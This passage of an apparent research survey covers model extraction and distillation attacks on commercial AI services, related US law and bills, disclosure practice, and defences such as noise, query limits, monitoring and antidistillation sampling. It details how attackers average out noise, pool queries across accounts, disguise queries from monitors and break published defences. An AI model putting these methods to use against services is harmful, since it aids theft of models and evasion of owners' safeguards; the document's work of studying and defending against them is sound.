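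This is fairly reassuring for a researcher who opens an account under their own name and stays within its query limits, but much less so for one who invents a customer identity, uses several accounts to avoid a rate limit or comes back after the owner has blocked them. Siva Kumar and colleagues assumed a legitimate user throughout. Anti-fraud law can apply to deception, and getting around a block looks like the technical trespass that even the narrow reading of the CFAA covers. An experiment that needs false accounts is therefore poorly suited to live testing without permission.

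Narayanan (2020), in *Research summary*, notes that their analysis also leaves out theft, intellectual property, wire fraud and privacy law, among other areas. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, an owner can sue someone who obtains a secret by improper means, which include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. Working out a model's parameters from its answers looks a lot like reverse engineering, but using a false account to get those answers would weaken that defence.

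Researchers who release thousands of answers collected from a language model may be republishing copyrighted text, because the answers sometimes reproduce long passages from books. They can avoid this by releasing their prompts and measurements without the answers.

Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that broad terms of service mostly deter researchers, who may drop a project or keep quiet about what they find after reading the terms, because criminals ignore them. The argument seems right about criminals, but it is weaker for companies, since a large company with a reputation and assets in the US has reason to care about a contract.

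All this is US law, and researchers elsewhere may have to comply with their own country's law as well as the service's terms. The safest course in any country is to get the owner's written permission, because contract and computer-misuse claims depend heavily on what the owner authorised. The owner may attach conditions to that permission, and it doesn't cover people whose data the model may reveal.

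### US bills that could reach academic work

The distillation campaigns that Anthropic and others alleged in 2026 have prompted several bills in the US Congress. Of these, H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), has the clearest implications for researchers. As introduced on April 15, it defines a model extraction attack as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The extraction must also involve getting round access controls, using false or unauthorised credentials, or breaking terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs in this way, so a breach of contract is enough.

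The bill targets foreign "entities of concern". Most of the definition covers organisations linked to China, Russia and other countries that the government may designate, but it also includes any foreign person who carries out or attempts a model extraction attack on an American-owned closed model. That would appear to include a doctoral student in Toronto who trains a copy of an American embedding model on the service's answers, against its terms, to measure the copy's fidelity. An American co-author who ran the same queries would not be covered, because the bill applies only to foreign persons.

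Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume and pattern, their concentration on particular capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, or their timing relative to the development of another model. An academic extraction experiment would usually match at least the first two. The definition excludes model training that complies with the owner's terms or has the owner's express permission, but has no exception for research.

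Some extraction research falls outside this definition. A proof involves no queries to a closed model, so neither Chen and colleagues' theorem nor its publication would qualify. Recovering the width of a language model might not qualify either, since a researcher who only wants to know the number isn't trying to build another model. Distillation research is the most likely to qualify, because researchers have to train a copy to get a result.

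In June the bill's sponsor also offered nearly the same text as an amendment to a defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). It would have the Commerce Department name attackers on a public website for up to five years. Officials would then vote on whether to restrict American exports to them, and the president could freeze their property in the US. The government is unlikely to use these powers against a student, but even a small risk of being listed could deter a university from approving the work.

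In July, Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation asked Congress to narrow the bill. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (2026), she supports it but objects that terms of service are private contracts, which differ between companies and change often. She would require both intentional account fraud and systematic extraction, and would add explicit safe harbours, which protect people from liability if they meet certain conditions, for academic research, open-source development and legitimate security testing. She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence whenever it names an attacker, since the accusation would probably come from an AI company.

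The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on April 22, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). In mid-November, Hansen was still urging the federal government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Authors planning an experiment for 2027 should check the status of the definition.

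Two other US bills would affect researchers less directly. One, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have NIST define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The bill is aimed at organisations connected to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, but its definition could still matter to academics elsewhere if companies copy it into their terms of service.

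The other bill concerns what people may share after they discover a threat. Senator Schiff's office explains in its summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), that AI developers hesitate to coordinate with competitors, and that the bill would give them a legal defence for coordinating in good faith against serious security risks. The summary from Representative Whitesides's office refers more broadly to "non-Federal entities", which might include a university that shares an attack with several companies. Neither summary describes protection for the queries a researcher sends to discover the attack.

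### How Carlini and colleagues disclosed the last-layer attack

Carlini and colleagues had the idea for the last-layer attack in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it. By their account, they realised in October 2023 that it would work on the services through which companies were selling language models. They built a proof of concept in November and sent notifications in December.

They notified every service they knew to be vulnerable to the attack, and several popular ones that weren't, in case a variant worked there. Anthropic's service, for example, was safe from the attack because it had never let customers adjust the scores of specific tokens. They later sent advance copies of the paper to everyone it might affect.

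The researchers then waited the 90 days customary in computer security. Google changed its service after that period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. The first version of the paper is dated March 11, and the paper appeared later that year at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

OpenAI approved the extraction of its models' last layers beforehand and checked the results afterwards. The researchers then deleted all the data from the attack. They published the widths of three older models, which OpenAI had retired by then, but withheld the widths of two GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request.

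The companies' fixes made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Both limited customers' ability to adjust scores and see probabilities in the same query. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this raises the cost about tenfold, so an attack that had cost $12 would still cost only about $120. They also published versions of the attack for services that return no probabilities at all. Readers therefore got a method that could still work, at a higher cost, on services that had already added defenses.

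Publishing those versions was probably still right. A developer who read only about the original attack might have hidden the probabilities and assumed the problem was solved. By March the owners had also known about the attack for about three months and had decided how much of it they were willing to block, and the researchers couldn't make them block more.

This history is a good model for other authors, but some of it would be hard to repeat. One of the fourteen researchers worked at OpenAI and most of the others at Google DeepMind, so they could find the right person and get an answer much more easily than most academics. An independent researcher may hear nothing. Permission also gave OpenAI some influence over the paper. Here the paper left out only two numbers and kept the whole method, but an owner could ask for much more to be removed. Before the experiment, authors should agree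 with the owner in writing on what the owner may ask them to leave out and when they will be free to publish.

They should also agree on what happens if someone else publishes first. Another group found the same flaw at about the same time. If that group had published in January 2024, keeping quiet until March would have protected nobody and might have delayed useful advice to other services.

If an owner doesn't reply, the authors can go to an organisation that coordinates reports of security flaws. Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) do this in many countries, and CISA does it for the US government. Under its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, OpenAI may in certain circumstances tell such bodies, or the public, about flaws it finds in other companies' software without the vendor's consent. Researchers whose emails to an AI company have gone unanswered can cite this policy as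 a precedent.

### When a result has no single owner

Chen and colleagues could not have followed the same procedure, because there was no single owner to notify and no patch to wait for. A 90-day delay would have kept the proof from other researchers without making any model less vulnerable.

Security organisations sometimes issue warnings about a whole class of systems. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite a CERT notice that classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method, are vulnerable to attacks that make them give wrong answers. Such a notice can reach people who don't read research papers. A notice about Chen and colleagues' theorem would have been of little use, because almost no operator would have had anything to do in response.

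The theorem's assumptions are a better guide to whether anyone needs a warning. If the authors can name a service that meets all of them, they should write to its owner before publishing, even if they have never sent it a query. Otherwise, they can publish at once. The answer can change, as it did for the last-layer attack between 2020 and 2023, so authors should check current services shortly before publishing.

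Disclosure practices are harder to apply to a better method of distillation, because it has many potential victims and none of them can remove the weakness completely. Early notice could still help them, for example by giving them time to search their logs for the new pattern of queries. A short, fixed delay before publication seems reasonable if the companies say they can use it. An indefinite delay would amount to a decision not to publish, and the authors should defend it as one.

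### Choosing what to release

By this stage the authors have a paper and probably a good deal of code and data. They can release all, some or none of this material, and each choice about what to withhold denies different things to readers and attackers.

| What the authors release | What readers can check | What an attacker doesn't get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full code, including the part that queries a live service | Everything, until the service changes | Nothing |
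| Code that runs only on toy or open models | The method, but not the live results or their cost | A ready-made connection to a live service |
| Full code after the owner has had time to fix the flaw | Everything about the method, but months later | A tool that works while the service is still exposed |
| A paper or code with some details left out | Only the parts that don't depend on those details | The missing details, until someone rediscovers them |

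Publishing full code is the best protection against mistakes. Later researchers found that two celebrated extractions of large networks were less complete than they appeared. Readers can find such problems much more easily if they can run the experiment themselves. Full code for a theorem about networks that no service sells gives an attacker almost nothing, so there is little reason to withhold it.

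When an attack works on real services, releasing code that runs only on open models is a good compromise. Readers can test the method on models whose parameters they can look up, which is in some ways a better check than repeating the live attack. An attacker would have to write the part that connects to a commercial service, but that is a small job for a good programmer. The restriction mainly stops people who can't write that part themselves, and someone who can run a method but not invent one may well be able to.

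Delaying the release of attack code helps only if somebody will use the time to defend against the attack, as the model owners did with the last-layer attack. If nobody can fix the problem, a delay makes it harder for readers to verify the paper while the claim is new, and slows attackers by a few months at most. During a delay, authors can still help others verify the paper by giving the code to reviewers or to researchers who ask for it.

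Leaving out details is hardest on readers, who have to take part of the paper on trust. It matters a lot which details authors omit. The widths of the GPT-3.5 models mainly interested OpenAI's competitors, and anyone could check the method without them. Before the fix, a competitor could have found those widths for $200 and $800, so withholding them also did little to stop a determined attacker. Prompts that make a commercial model reveal its hidden reasoning are different, because someone copying the model can use them the same day. Authors could describe what kind of prompt worked and how often, and share the wording only with the affected companies and with researchers who want to replicate the result.

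Omitting a crucial step of the method is harder to justify, because other developers couldn't test whether their own services were vulnerable, and an expert attacker might work out the missing step anyway. If a paper would be too dangerous with the step and impossible to verify without it, the authors should consider whether to publish it at all.

Authors should also decide whether to release data separately from whether to release code. Anyone who downloads a large collection of a commercial model's answers can start distilling the model without querying it. Releasing the extracted model is worse, since it gives everyone what the attack was meant to steal. Readers usually need neither to check the paper, because they can repeat the experiment on an open model. The authors can then delete what they took from the commercial model, as Carlini and colleagues did. Nobody can reanalyse the deleted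 data if a doubt arises later, so the authors need to record their error measurements carefully before deleting it.

A careful release can still have unintended effects, so authors should consider what other researchers could combine it with, even if their own attack recovers only a single layer. SAFR AI's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs* describes privacy attacks that originally needed a model's weights. SAFR AI combined them with published work on model stealing, so that the attacks needed only the model's scores. It also recovered more than half of the training set from language models that had been fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of data). The same techniques can help people find out whether a developer used sensitive data without permission.

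## Checking whether theory leads to a safeguard

Chen and colleagues suggest two safeguards that might follow from understanding why extraction is easy. An owner could add noise to a model's answers and try to prove that the noise makes learning from them hard, or could use lower bounds on query complexity to decide how many queries to allow each user. Other researchers have worked on both ideas.

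### Rounding the answers

Rounding is the simplest way to give customers less information. The toy logistic regression has weights 2 and −1 and constant 0.5. If a service rounds its three answers to two decimals, giving 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the same equations give weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and a constant of 0.49. Even if the service rounds to one decimal, the attacker gets 1.79, −0.81 and 0.41.

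An attacker can remove most of the remaining error with more queries. The printed answer changes from 0.62 to 0.63 where the true probability is 0.625, so the log-odds at that input are ln(0.625/0.375), with no rounding error. The attacker knows that this change happens between the first two inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 0), and can locate it to within a millionth in about 20 queries by repeatedly halving the interval. Three such points determine the whole model if their equations are independent. Rounding therefore increases the number of queries the attack needs from three to about 60.

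Attacks on ReLU networks measure slopes, which rounding disturbs more. If outputs are rounded to two decimals, the difference between two of them can be wrong by up to 0.01. That error can change the measured slope by as much as 1 over a distance of 0.01, but by at most 0.01 over a distance of 1. An attacker can therefore reduce the error by taking longer steps, provided that no neuron switches on or off along the way. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Noman and colleagues recovered models from outputs rounded like this.

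### Adding noise

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues listed noise among the promising defences that would easily break their attack. How well this defence works depends on the kind of noise.

Suppose the service adds fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every probability. A single query at (0, 0) gives the constant with a typical error of about 0.21. But the attacker can repeat the query and average the answers. Independent errors partly cancel, so averaging n queries reduces noise of size s to s/√n. After 100 queries the noise falls to 0.005 and the error in the constant to about 0.02, and 10,000 queries reduce both by another factor of ten. If the owner adds ten times as much noise, the attacker needs 100 times as many queries, but an honest customer who asks once gets an answer with the full noise.

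The trade is even worse for a service that returns only labels. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, considered a service that reverses each label with probability ρ, where ρ is below one half. An attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. If the attack needs q queries without noise, they prove that it needs about

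8q ln(q/δ)/(1 − 2ρ)²

with noise, where 2δ is the attacker's chance of failure. For q = 900, ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.8 million queries. In their experiments, an algorithm designed for noisy labels did far better. It extracted a linear classifier with 64 features in 36,546 queries, which would have cost $3.65 at Amazon's prices. Without noise, a different algorithm needed 900 queries, or $0.09. Meanwhile, a customer of a model that is right 95% of the time would get the right answer only 59% of the time.

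A service can stop an attacker from averaging out the noise in repeated answers by computing the noise from the input, so that the same input always gets the same answer. The attacker then has to send slightly different inputs, such as (0, 0), (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001). The true answers are almost identical but the noise is different, so averaging works again. To prevent this, the service would have to give neighbouring inputs similar noise. But then its answers come from a smooth, slightly distorted model, which the attacker can copy instead.

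A more sophisticated form of input-dependent noise does better. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a defence by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues that answers each query with a new classifier, drawn at random from a group of similar ones. The classifiers agree on clear cases but disagree close to the decision boundary, where efficient attacks send most of their queries. Those attacks failed because about half the labels they received were wrong. A cruder attack succeeded by sending random inputs, adding up those with positive labels and subtracting those with negative ones, which gives a total that points roughly in the direction of the weights. This took up to 10,000 queries for a rough copy and about 10 million for one with an error of 0.001, or about $1 and $1,000 at the same prices. Chandrasekaran and colleagues consider this type of noise the most promising, but it makes extraction more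 expensive without guaranteeing security.

How much noise an owner should accept also depends on what the model is for. Errors that are tolerable in a film recommender could be unacceptable in a medical model. *Model Privacy* (2025) offers a statistical framework for comparing defences by how much they hinder attackers and how much they reduce the model's usefulness to honest customers.

### Noise and provable hardness

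Chen and colleagues hoped for a proof that attackers can't learn from noisy answers. It could show either that the answers contain too little information or that extracting the information would take too much computation. Learning parity with noise, a well-known problem in cryptography, is a candidate for the second kind. A secret string of n bits determines which positions of an n-bit input count. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1, and 0 otherwise, except that noise occasionally reverses it. Roughly n answers to random inputs contain enough information to find the secret, but the fastest known methods for finding it take almost exponential time.

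An attacker who chooses the inputs can avoid this difficulty. *Lecture 19*, a set of notes by Ozer and Yun (2026) from an MIT course, describes the method. The attacker asks about a random input, then asks again with one bit flipped. If both answers are correct, they differ exactly when that bit affects the answer. With a noise rate of 10%, both are correct at least 80% of the time, so a majority vote over a modest number of repetitions can show whether the bit matters. The attack takes little more than n queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. A problem that noise makes hard to solve from random examples can therefore still be easy for someone with query access.

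*Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026) proves a similar result for a single ReLU neuron that holds even if an adversary corrupts the answers. The algorithm's average error is at most a constant multiple of the best that any ReLU could achieve on the corrupted answers, plus a small ε. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs at most d + 1/p queries, where d is the number of inputs and p is the fraction of Gaussian inputs that switch the neuron on. Corruption limits the copy's accuracy but barely increases the number of queries.

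### What a safe query limit requires

An upper bound on query complexity means that some attack needs no more than that many queries, and a lower bound means that no attack can succeed with fewer. If the best known attack on a model takes 10,000 queries, allowing each customer 9,000 may not be safe, because somebody may find an attack that takes 1,000. Only a lower bound can justify a limit, and Chen and colleagues' main theorem is an upper bound.

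Diakonikolas and colleagues prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the number of queries needed. A neuron that is on for one input in a million takes about a million queries to learn, because the attacker first has to find an input that switches it on. An owner could safely allow many queries to such a neuron, but it would return zero for almost every customer.

For a logistic regression that returns unrounded probabilities, the bounds match at 1,001 queries for a model with 1,000 features. At Google's 2016 minimum price, that many queries cost about $0.50. Because an attacker can wait, the limit would have to apply for as long as the model stays in use. A shop that uses the model to check 50 payments a day would send 1,000 queries in 20 days and then have to stop using the service.

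Even this limit wouldn't protect much. After 900 well-chosen queries, an attacker knows the constant and 899 of the 1,000 weights, which may be enough for a good copy. The lower bound also assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the weights beforehand. Suppose a model has two weights and no constant, and the attacker knows that both weights are whole numbers from 0 to 9. If the input (10, 1) gives log-odds of 37, the weights must be 3 and 7, so one query reveals both. A bound used to justify a query limit has to allow for approximate copies and for what real attackers already know.

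A lower bound on the number of queries needed to extract a model can protect its owner only if it applies to the model being sold. Chen and colleagues prove one for their narrow-bump network, where the number of queries needed grows without limit as the bump gets narrower and taller. Some networks are therefore very hard to learn, but the proof doesn't cover a typical spam filter. The filter's owner would need a lower bound for that filter or for networks like it.

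### Why limits per user weaken

Each query to a logistic regression gives an equation about the same model, no matter who sends it. Ten customers who send 101 queries each can pool 1,010 equations, enough to recover a model with 1,000 features, even though each customer stays far below a limit of 1,000 queries. They can write all the queries in advance, so they don't need to coordinate during the attack. The accounts in Anthropic's February 2026 allegations averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, so a limit of 1,000 per account might have made little difference.

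An owner could limit the total number of answers to all customers instead. *OML* (2024), which proposes a way to distribute models while keeping control over their use, gives a formula for such a cap. To prevent a copy with error ε, except with probability δ, the total number of answers N must satisfy

N < c(d + log(1/δ))/ε²,

where d measures the complexity of the model and c is a constant. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. A service that exceeds the cap is vulnerable, but one that stays below it isn't necessarily safe, and without a value for c nobody can turn the formula into a number of queries. If d is 1,001 and ε is 0.1, d/ε² is about 100,000, which a popular service could use up in a day. *OML* also proves that no scheme of its kind is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited queries and computing power.

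*QUEEN* (2024) limits how many sensitive queries the service answers honestly, rather than how many it answers. Its theorem describes how good a copy a given learning algorithm can produce from the honest answers. To set a safe limit, the model's owner would still need to know that no attacker has a better algorithm.

Raising the price of queries has the same problem as limiting their number. To make 1,001 queries cost $10,000, a service would have to charge about $10 each. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes requiring computation from users instead of money. But to require more from attackers than from honest customers, the service has to tell them apart, and the obvious way is to examine their queries.

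### Karchmer's limit on watching queries

In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) asks whether a defence that watches queries could be proved secure. Karchmer calls such a defence complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers before they can copy the model. A defence with both properties could be provably secure. If it allows only queries that resemble random examples, an attacker can do no better than learn from random examples, and there are good reasons to think this is infeasible for some models.

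Karchmer's main theorem shows that this plan fails for an important class of models, those computable by polynomial-size decision trees. For this class, no efficient defence of this kind can be sound if it is complete in even a basic sense. The theorem assumes that learning parity with noise is hard even for subexponential-time algorithms. The attacker uses this hardness to disguise queries.

The method of disguise comes from *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021). Suppose the model returns 1 if exactly one of the first and third bits of a four-bit input is 1, and the attacker wants the answer for 1000 without asking for it. The attacker asks about two random inputs, 0110 and 1101, and gets 1 for both. Adding these to 1000, bit by bit and without carrying, gives 0011. The attacker asks about that input too and gets 1 again. Adding the three answers in the same way gives 1, the answer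 for 1000.

A monitor could defeat this version by trying different sums of the queries it has seen. In the full method, the attacker requests answers for many random inputs, adds a secret subset of those inputs to the real query, and flips a few random bits of the result. To discover the real query, the monitor would have to solve a version of the noisy parity problem. The attacker can undo the disguise because they know which inputs went into the sum. For decision trees, this doesn't give the correct answer to each query, but the attacker can combine all the answers to find which small groups of input bits matter and build a copy from those.

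An efficient monitor can't distinguish these queries from random ones, so it must either let the attacker through or block honest customers who send random inputs. Canetti and Karchmer also adapt the method to work against an intermediary that changes the answers. The attacker mixes queries whose answers it already knows with the disguised ones. The intermediary can't tell them apart, so it can't reliably falsify only the answers the attacker needs.

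The theorem covers only defences that examine the distribution of queries, but a service can also look at payment details, network addresses and links between accounts. It assumes that honest customers send random strings of bits, whereas real customers send photographs or sentences, which are much harder to imitate. Karchmer extends the disguise to some other distributions in which the features are independent, but only for models that depend on very few features. The attack also needs a polynomial number of queries, which could be far more than any service would allow. The theorem is therefore good evidence that monitoring alone won't become provably secure, but weak evidence about whether a particular monitor catches real copiers.

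### Networks that nobody can copy efficiently

The clearest sequel to the 2021 theorem is by the same three researchers and a fourth. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) prove that no efficient algorithm can learn all ReLU networks of polynomial size and a certain constant depth, even approximately and even with exact answers to any queries. They assume only that at least one of two standard cryptographic problems is hard.

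The proof uses networks that compute pseudorandom functions. The outputs of such a function look random to any efficient observer without the secret key. An attacker who could learn the network from queries could predict its outputs, which would break the cryptography. Attackers may submit any real numbers, not just strings of bits, so the construction must ensure that these other inputs reveal nothing extra.

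This proves that extraction can be hard, but only for networks with no commercial use. Customers pay for a spam filter because its answers follow a pattern, and an attacker can learn that pattern too. An owner could add a small pseudorandom term, fixed for each input, to a useful model's answers so that no efficient attacker could make a functionally equivalent copy. But the attacker wouldn't want to reproduce this noise, because a copy without it would probably be more accurate than the service.

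It's also unclear at what depth extraction becomes hard. Efficient attacks exist for every network with one hidden layer but, if the cryptographic assumptions hold, not for some networks above a certain constant depth. For two hidden layers, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues prove hardness only for learning from random examples. They think finding the depth at which learning from queries becomes hard is closely related to an old open question about the simplest circuits that can compute pseudorandom functions.

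Other hardness results protect against narrower goals. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (2022) proves that making a copy that is accurate on every input can require an impractical number of queries, however the attacker chooses them. A copy with a small average error remains feasible, and that is enough for most copiers. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) considers an auditor who can ask only a restricted type of question about how a model treats different groups. It proves that finding a small set of such questions that identifies the model is NP-complete. But this result concerns the hardest cases, and an attacker can use a larger set or settle for partial identification. In one of the paper's examples, an audit removes 5.64 bits of uncertainty about which of 1,000 possible models a company is using, leaving about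 20 candidates.

Chen, Klivans and Meka were therefore right that studying the easy case could help find a hard one. But by late 2026 their line of work had not produced a provable safeguard that the owner of a useful model could adopt, so authors who cite such a safeguard as a benefit should present it as a research aim.

### A defence designed around the attack

Understanding an attack can also suggest a defence that comes without a proof. NC State's press release *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI* (November 2025) announced TraintoDefend, the first working defence against attacks that recover a network's parameters. It targets the step in which the attacker isolates a single neuron at the point where it switches on or off. TraintoDefend trains selected pairs of neurons to have similar weights, so that they should switch together and make each other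 harder to measure. Its developers, Kurian and Aysu, reported that existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

A year later, Wu and colleagues found that the attacks had been failing for a different reason. Neurons with similar weights often switch separately, so the attacks could still measure them one at a time, but they then grouped measurements from different neurons together. The old rule treated two measurements as coming from the same neuron if enough of their weights matched. If three matches were enough, for example, it would merge neurons with weights (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3, 9). Wu and colleagues instead compared all the weights at once, along with the constants. On six small networks for recognising digits, this raised the share of first-layer neurons whose weights they could recover, up to sign and scale, from 0% to 100%.

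They changed only how the attacker processed the measurements, which a service can't see or control. Their test assumed that the service had no query limits, monitoring or noise, so TraintoDefend might still add some protection to a service that has them. But the 48-hour result measured how long the old attack would run without succeeding, and a reader could easily have mistaken that for the strength of the defence. Authors who propose a safeguard alongside an attack should find out which step of the attack it stops, then try to get that step working again, as an attacker who knows about the safeguard would.

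## Checking which defences work in tests and in use

Without a proof that a useful model is hard to copy, its owner has to rely on defences that have worked in experiments. An author who names such a defence in a paper should know what kind of attacker it was tested against, how much worse it made the copy, and how much it degraded the service for honest customers. Published tests often cover only some of these points.

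Some defences change the model's answers so that a copy learns less from them, while others look for suspicious patterns of use. An owner can also mark the answers to recognise a copy later, or restrict what customers can see and do. These defences have separate aims. For example, marking the answers can let an owner show that someone copied the model, but it doesn't make the copy any worse.

### Changing the answers

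A language model writes by drawing each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible tokens. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) raises the probability of tokens that would make a copy worse if it trained on them. The owner doesn't have the copier's model, so ADS uses a small stand-in called a proxy student. The owner measures the proxy's loss on a set of problems beforehand and works out which small change to its parameters would raise that loss fastest.

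When the service writes an answer, it calculates the proxy's probabilities for the next token twice, once with the normal parameters and once after moving them a small distance ε in the harmful direction. If the move makes a token more likely, then training on that token would push a student roughly the same way. The bonus for token t is

Δ(t) = [ln q′(t) − ln q(t)]/ε,

where q and q′ are the proxy's probabilities before and after the move. The service then draws t with a probability proportional to p(t)·e^(λΔ(t)), where p(t) is the target model's own probability (at the normal temperature) and λ sets the strength of the defence.

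Suppose the next word is "so" or "thus", and both the target and the proxy give them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. Moving the proxy's parameters by ε = 0.01 changes its probabilities to 0.588 and 0.412, so the bonuses are about −2 and +3. With λ = 0.1, the service writes "so" 48% of the time and "thus" 52%. An honest customer wouldn't notice, but a copier who trains on thousands of answers receives many small pushes in the wrong direction. A larger λ strengthens this effect but also makes the service choose words that damage the answer.

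Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, tested ADS on grade-school maths problems. The target was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, the proxy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the copy started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They focused on settings where the target still solved at least 70% of the problems. In these settings, ADS lowered the copy's accuracy by about 40% and the target's by about 20% when the copier asked each of 5,231 questions once and trained on the unaltered answers.

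ADS was designed to stop that kind of copier. Libon and colleagues also let the copier process the answers in ordinary ways on the copier's own computer, which takes no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence. The copy's accuracy rose significantly across the whole range of settings. They weren't looking for the strongest possible attack, and they conclude that small, realistic changes in what the copier can do are enough to reverse the conclusion about whether ADS works. They also cite Allouah and colleagues, who found that defences of this type are much weaker against a copier who adapts to them.

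Libon and colleagues recommend that every test of a defence specify how many queries the copier can make, how many different questions it has, and which features of the service it can use. Researchers usually combine the first two into one number. But a copier with 5,000 questions and 20,000 queries has options that a copier with 5,000 of each lacks, and good questions are often harder to get than more queries. A defence that works when a service only accepts a prompt and returns text may fail if the service offers any other feature.

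### What simpler changes cost

A service can also change its answers in cruder ways. In March, *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine variations, which paraphrased the answers, replaced some with deliberately wrong ones, cut them short, or removed the working. The target was Qwen3-14B, and the copy started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family. The copier sent 10,000 maths, programming and general instruction prompts once each and trained on the replies without checking them. Jiang chose this naive copier because a defence that fails against it should also fail against anyone more skilled.

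The maths results for five of the nine variations are below. The last column is calculated from the proportional losses that Jiang reports.

| Defence | Copy's score | Target's score, as customers see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.8% | 78.4% |
| Strongest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| Answers cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 68.2% |
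| Working removed | 31.4% | 12.6% |

All five defences hurt honest customers more than the copy. Deliberate errors lowered the target's score for customers by 18 points and the copy's by about one, though they also lowered the copy's marks for conversation by 7%. Paraphrasing didn't help at any strength, and the model doing the rewriting sometimes broke working programs the target had written. Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. The maths test has 500 problems, so a score near 68% has a standard error of about two points.

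Removing the working greatly affected the copy's maths but did not lower its programming score, which was 93.9% compared with 91.5% without a defence. Jiang suggests that a program already contains the reasoning behind it, so a copy can learn from the code alone.

The target's score of 12.6% is odd, though, because deleting the working from a finished solution shouldn't change its final answer. The score should have stayed near 78%. Either the deletion destroyed many of the final answers or the scoring program failed to recognise them. If the deletion destroyed them, the copy was trained largely on bad answers, and its score of 31.4% exaggerates how much a copier would lose by not seeing the reasoning. The harm to customers would be exaggerated too. Jiang's conclusion that this defence works only by ruining the service therefore needs another test.

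More generally, Jiang's measure of success ignores what the starting model could already do, because it divides the copy's score by the score of a copy trained without the defence. Suppose a model scores 60% before distillation, 68% after distillation from undefended answers, and 64% after distillation from defended ones. The ratio is 64/68, or 0.94, which suggests that the defence failed even though it removed half of the gain. Jiang deliberately began with a capable model, as a real copier would, so many of the ratios close to 1 could hide similar effects. Reporting the share of the gain that the defence removed would be better, but this requires the starting model's score.

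### Testing the same defence against several attacks

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published in October, presents a benchmark with six extraction attacks and ten defences. In the defence tests, the target was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the copy started from Qwen2.5-7B, and the copier had 1,000 queries and saw only text. Three of the defences change the answers: ADS; DOGe, which retrains part of the target so that its answers are poor training data for a copy; and Trace Rewriting, in which a language model rewrites each answer before the customer receives it.

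ADS clearly weakened copies made by one attack, which generates its own questions from a few starting ones. It had little effect on plain distillation, or on an attack that also trains the copy to prefer the target's answers to its own. DOGe's results were also mixed. Trace Rewriting made copies worse more consistently, but only modestly. Testing a defence against a single attack could therefore make it look effective or ineffective, depending on the attack.

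The benchmark has two limits as a test of answer-changing defences. It tests the copies but not how useful the changed answers are to honest customers, so it can't show whether Trace Rewriting's protection justifies any loss of usefulness. The copies may also have learned too little for any defence to make much difference. In a separate experiment with Llama models, copies made by plain distillation were about equally accurate whether the copier sent 100 queries or 10,000, which suggests that most of their measured ability came from the starting model. The campaigns that prompted companies to build these defences allegedly involved millions of exchanges with far stronger models.

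Companies already use some defences of this kind. Libon and colleagues describe two that a source code leak revealed in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In some sessions, the service added descriptions of tools that didn't exist, presumably to contaminate the data a copier was collecting. It also replaced some of the model's reasoning with summaries. Customers couldn't have evaluated either defence, because they didn't know about them.

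### Recognising suspicious use

A detector examines who is asking for answers and leaves the answers unchanged. MMD, one of the three detectors in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, is named after the statistical measure maximum mean discrepancy and examines queries in batches of 50. A small language model turns each query into a list of numbers, which the detector uses to calculate how similar any two queries are. In simplified form, the detector then adds the average similarity within the new batch to the average similarity within honest traffic, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two.

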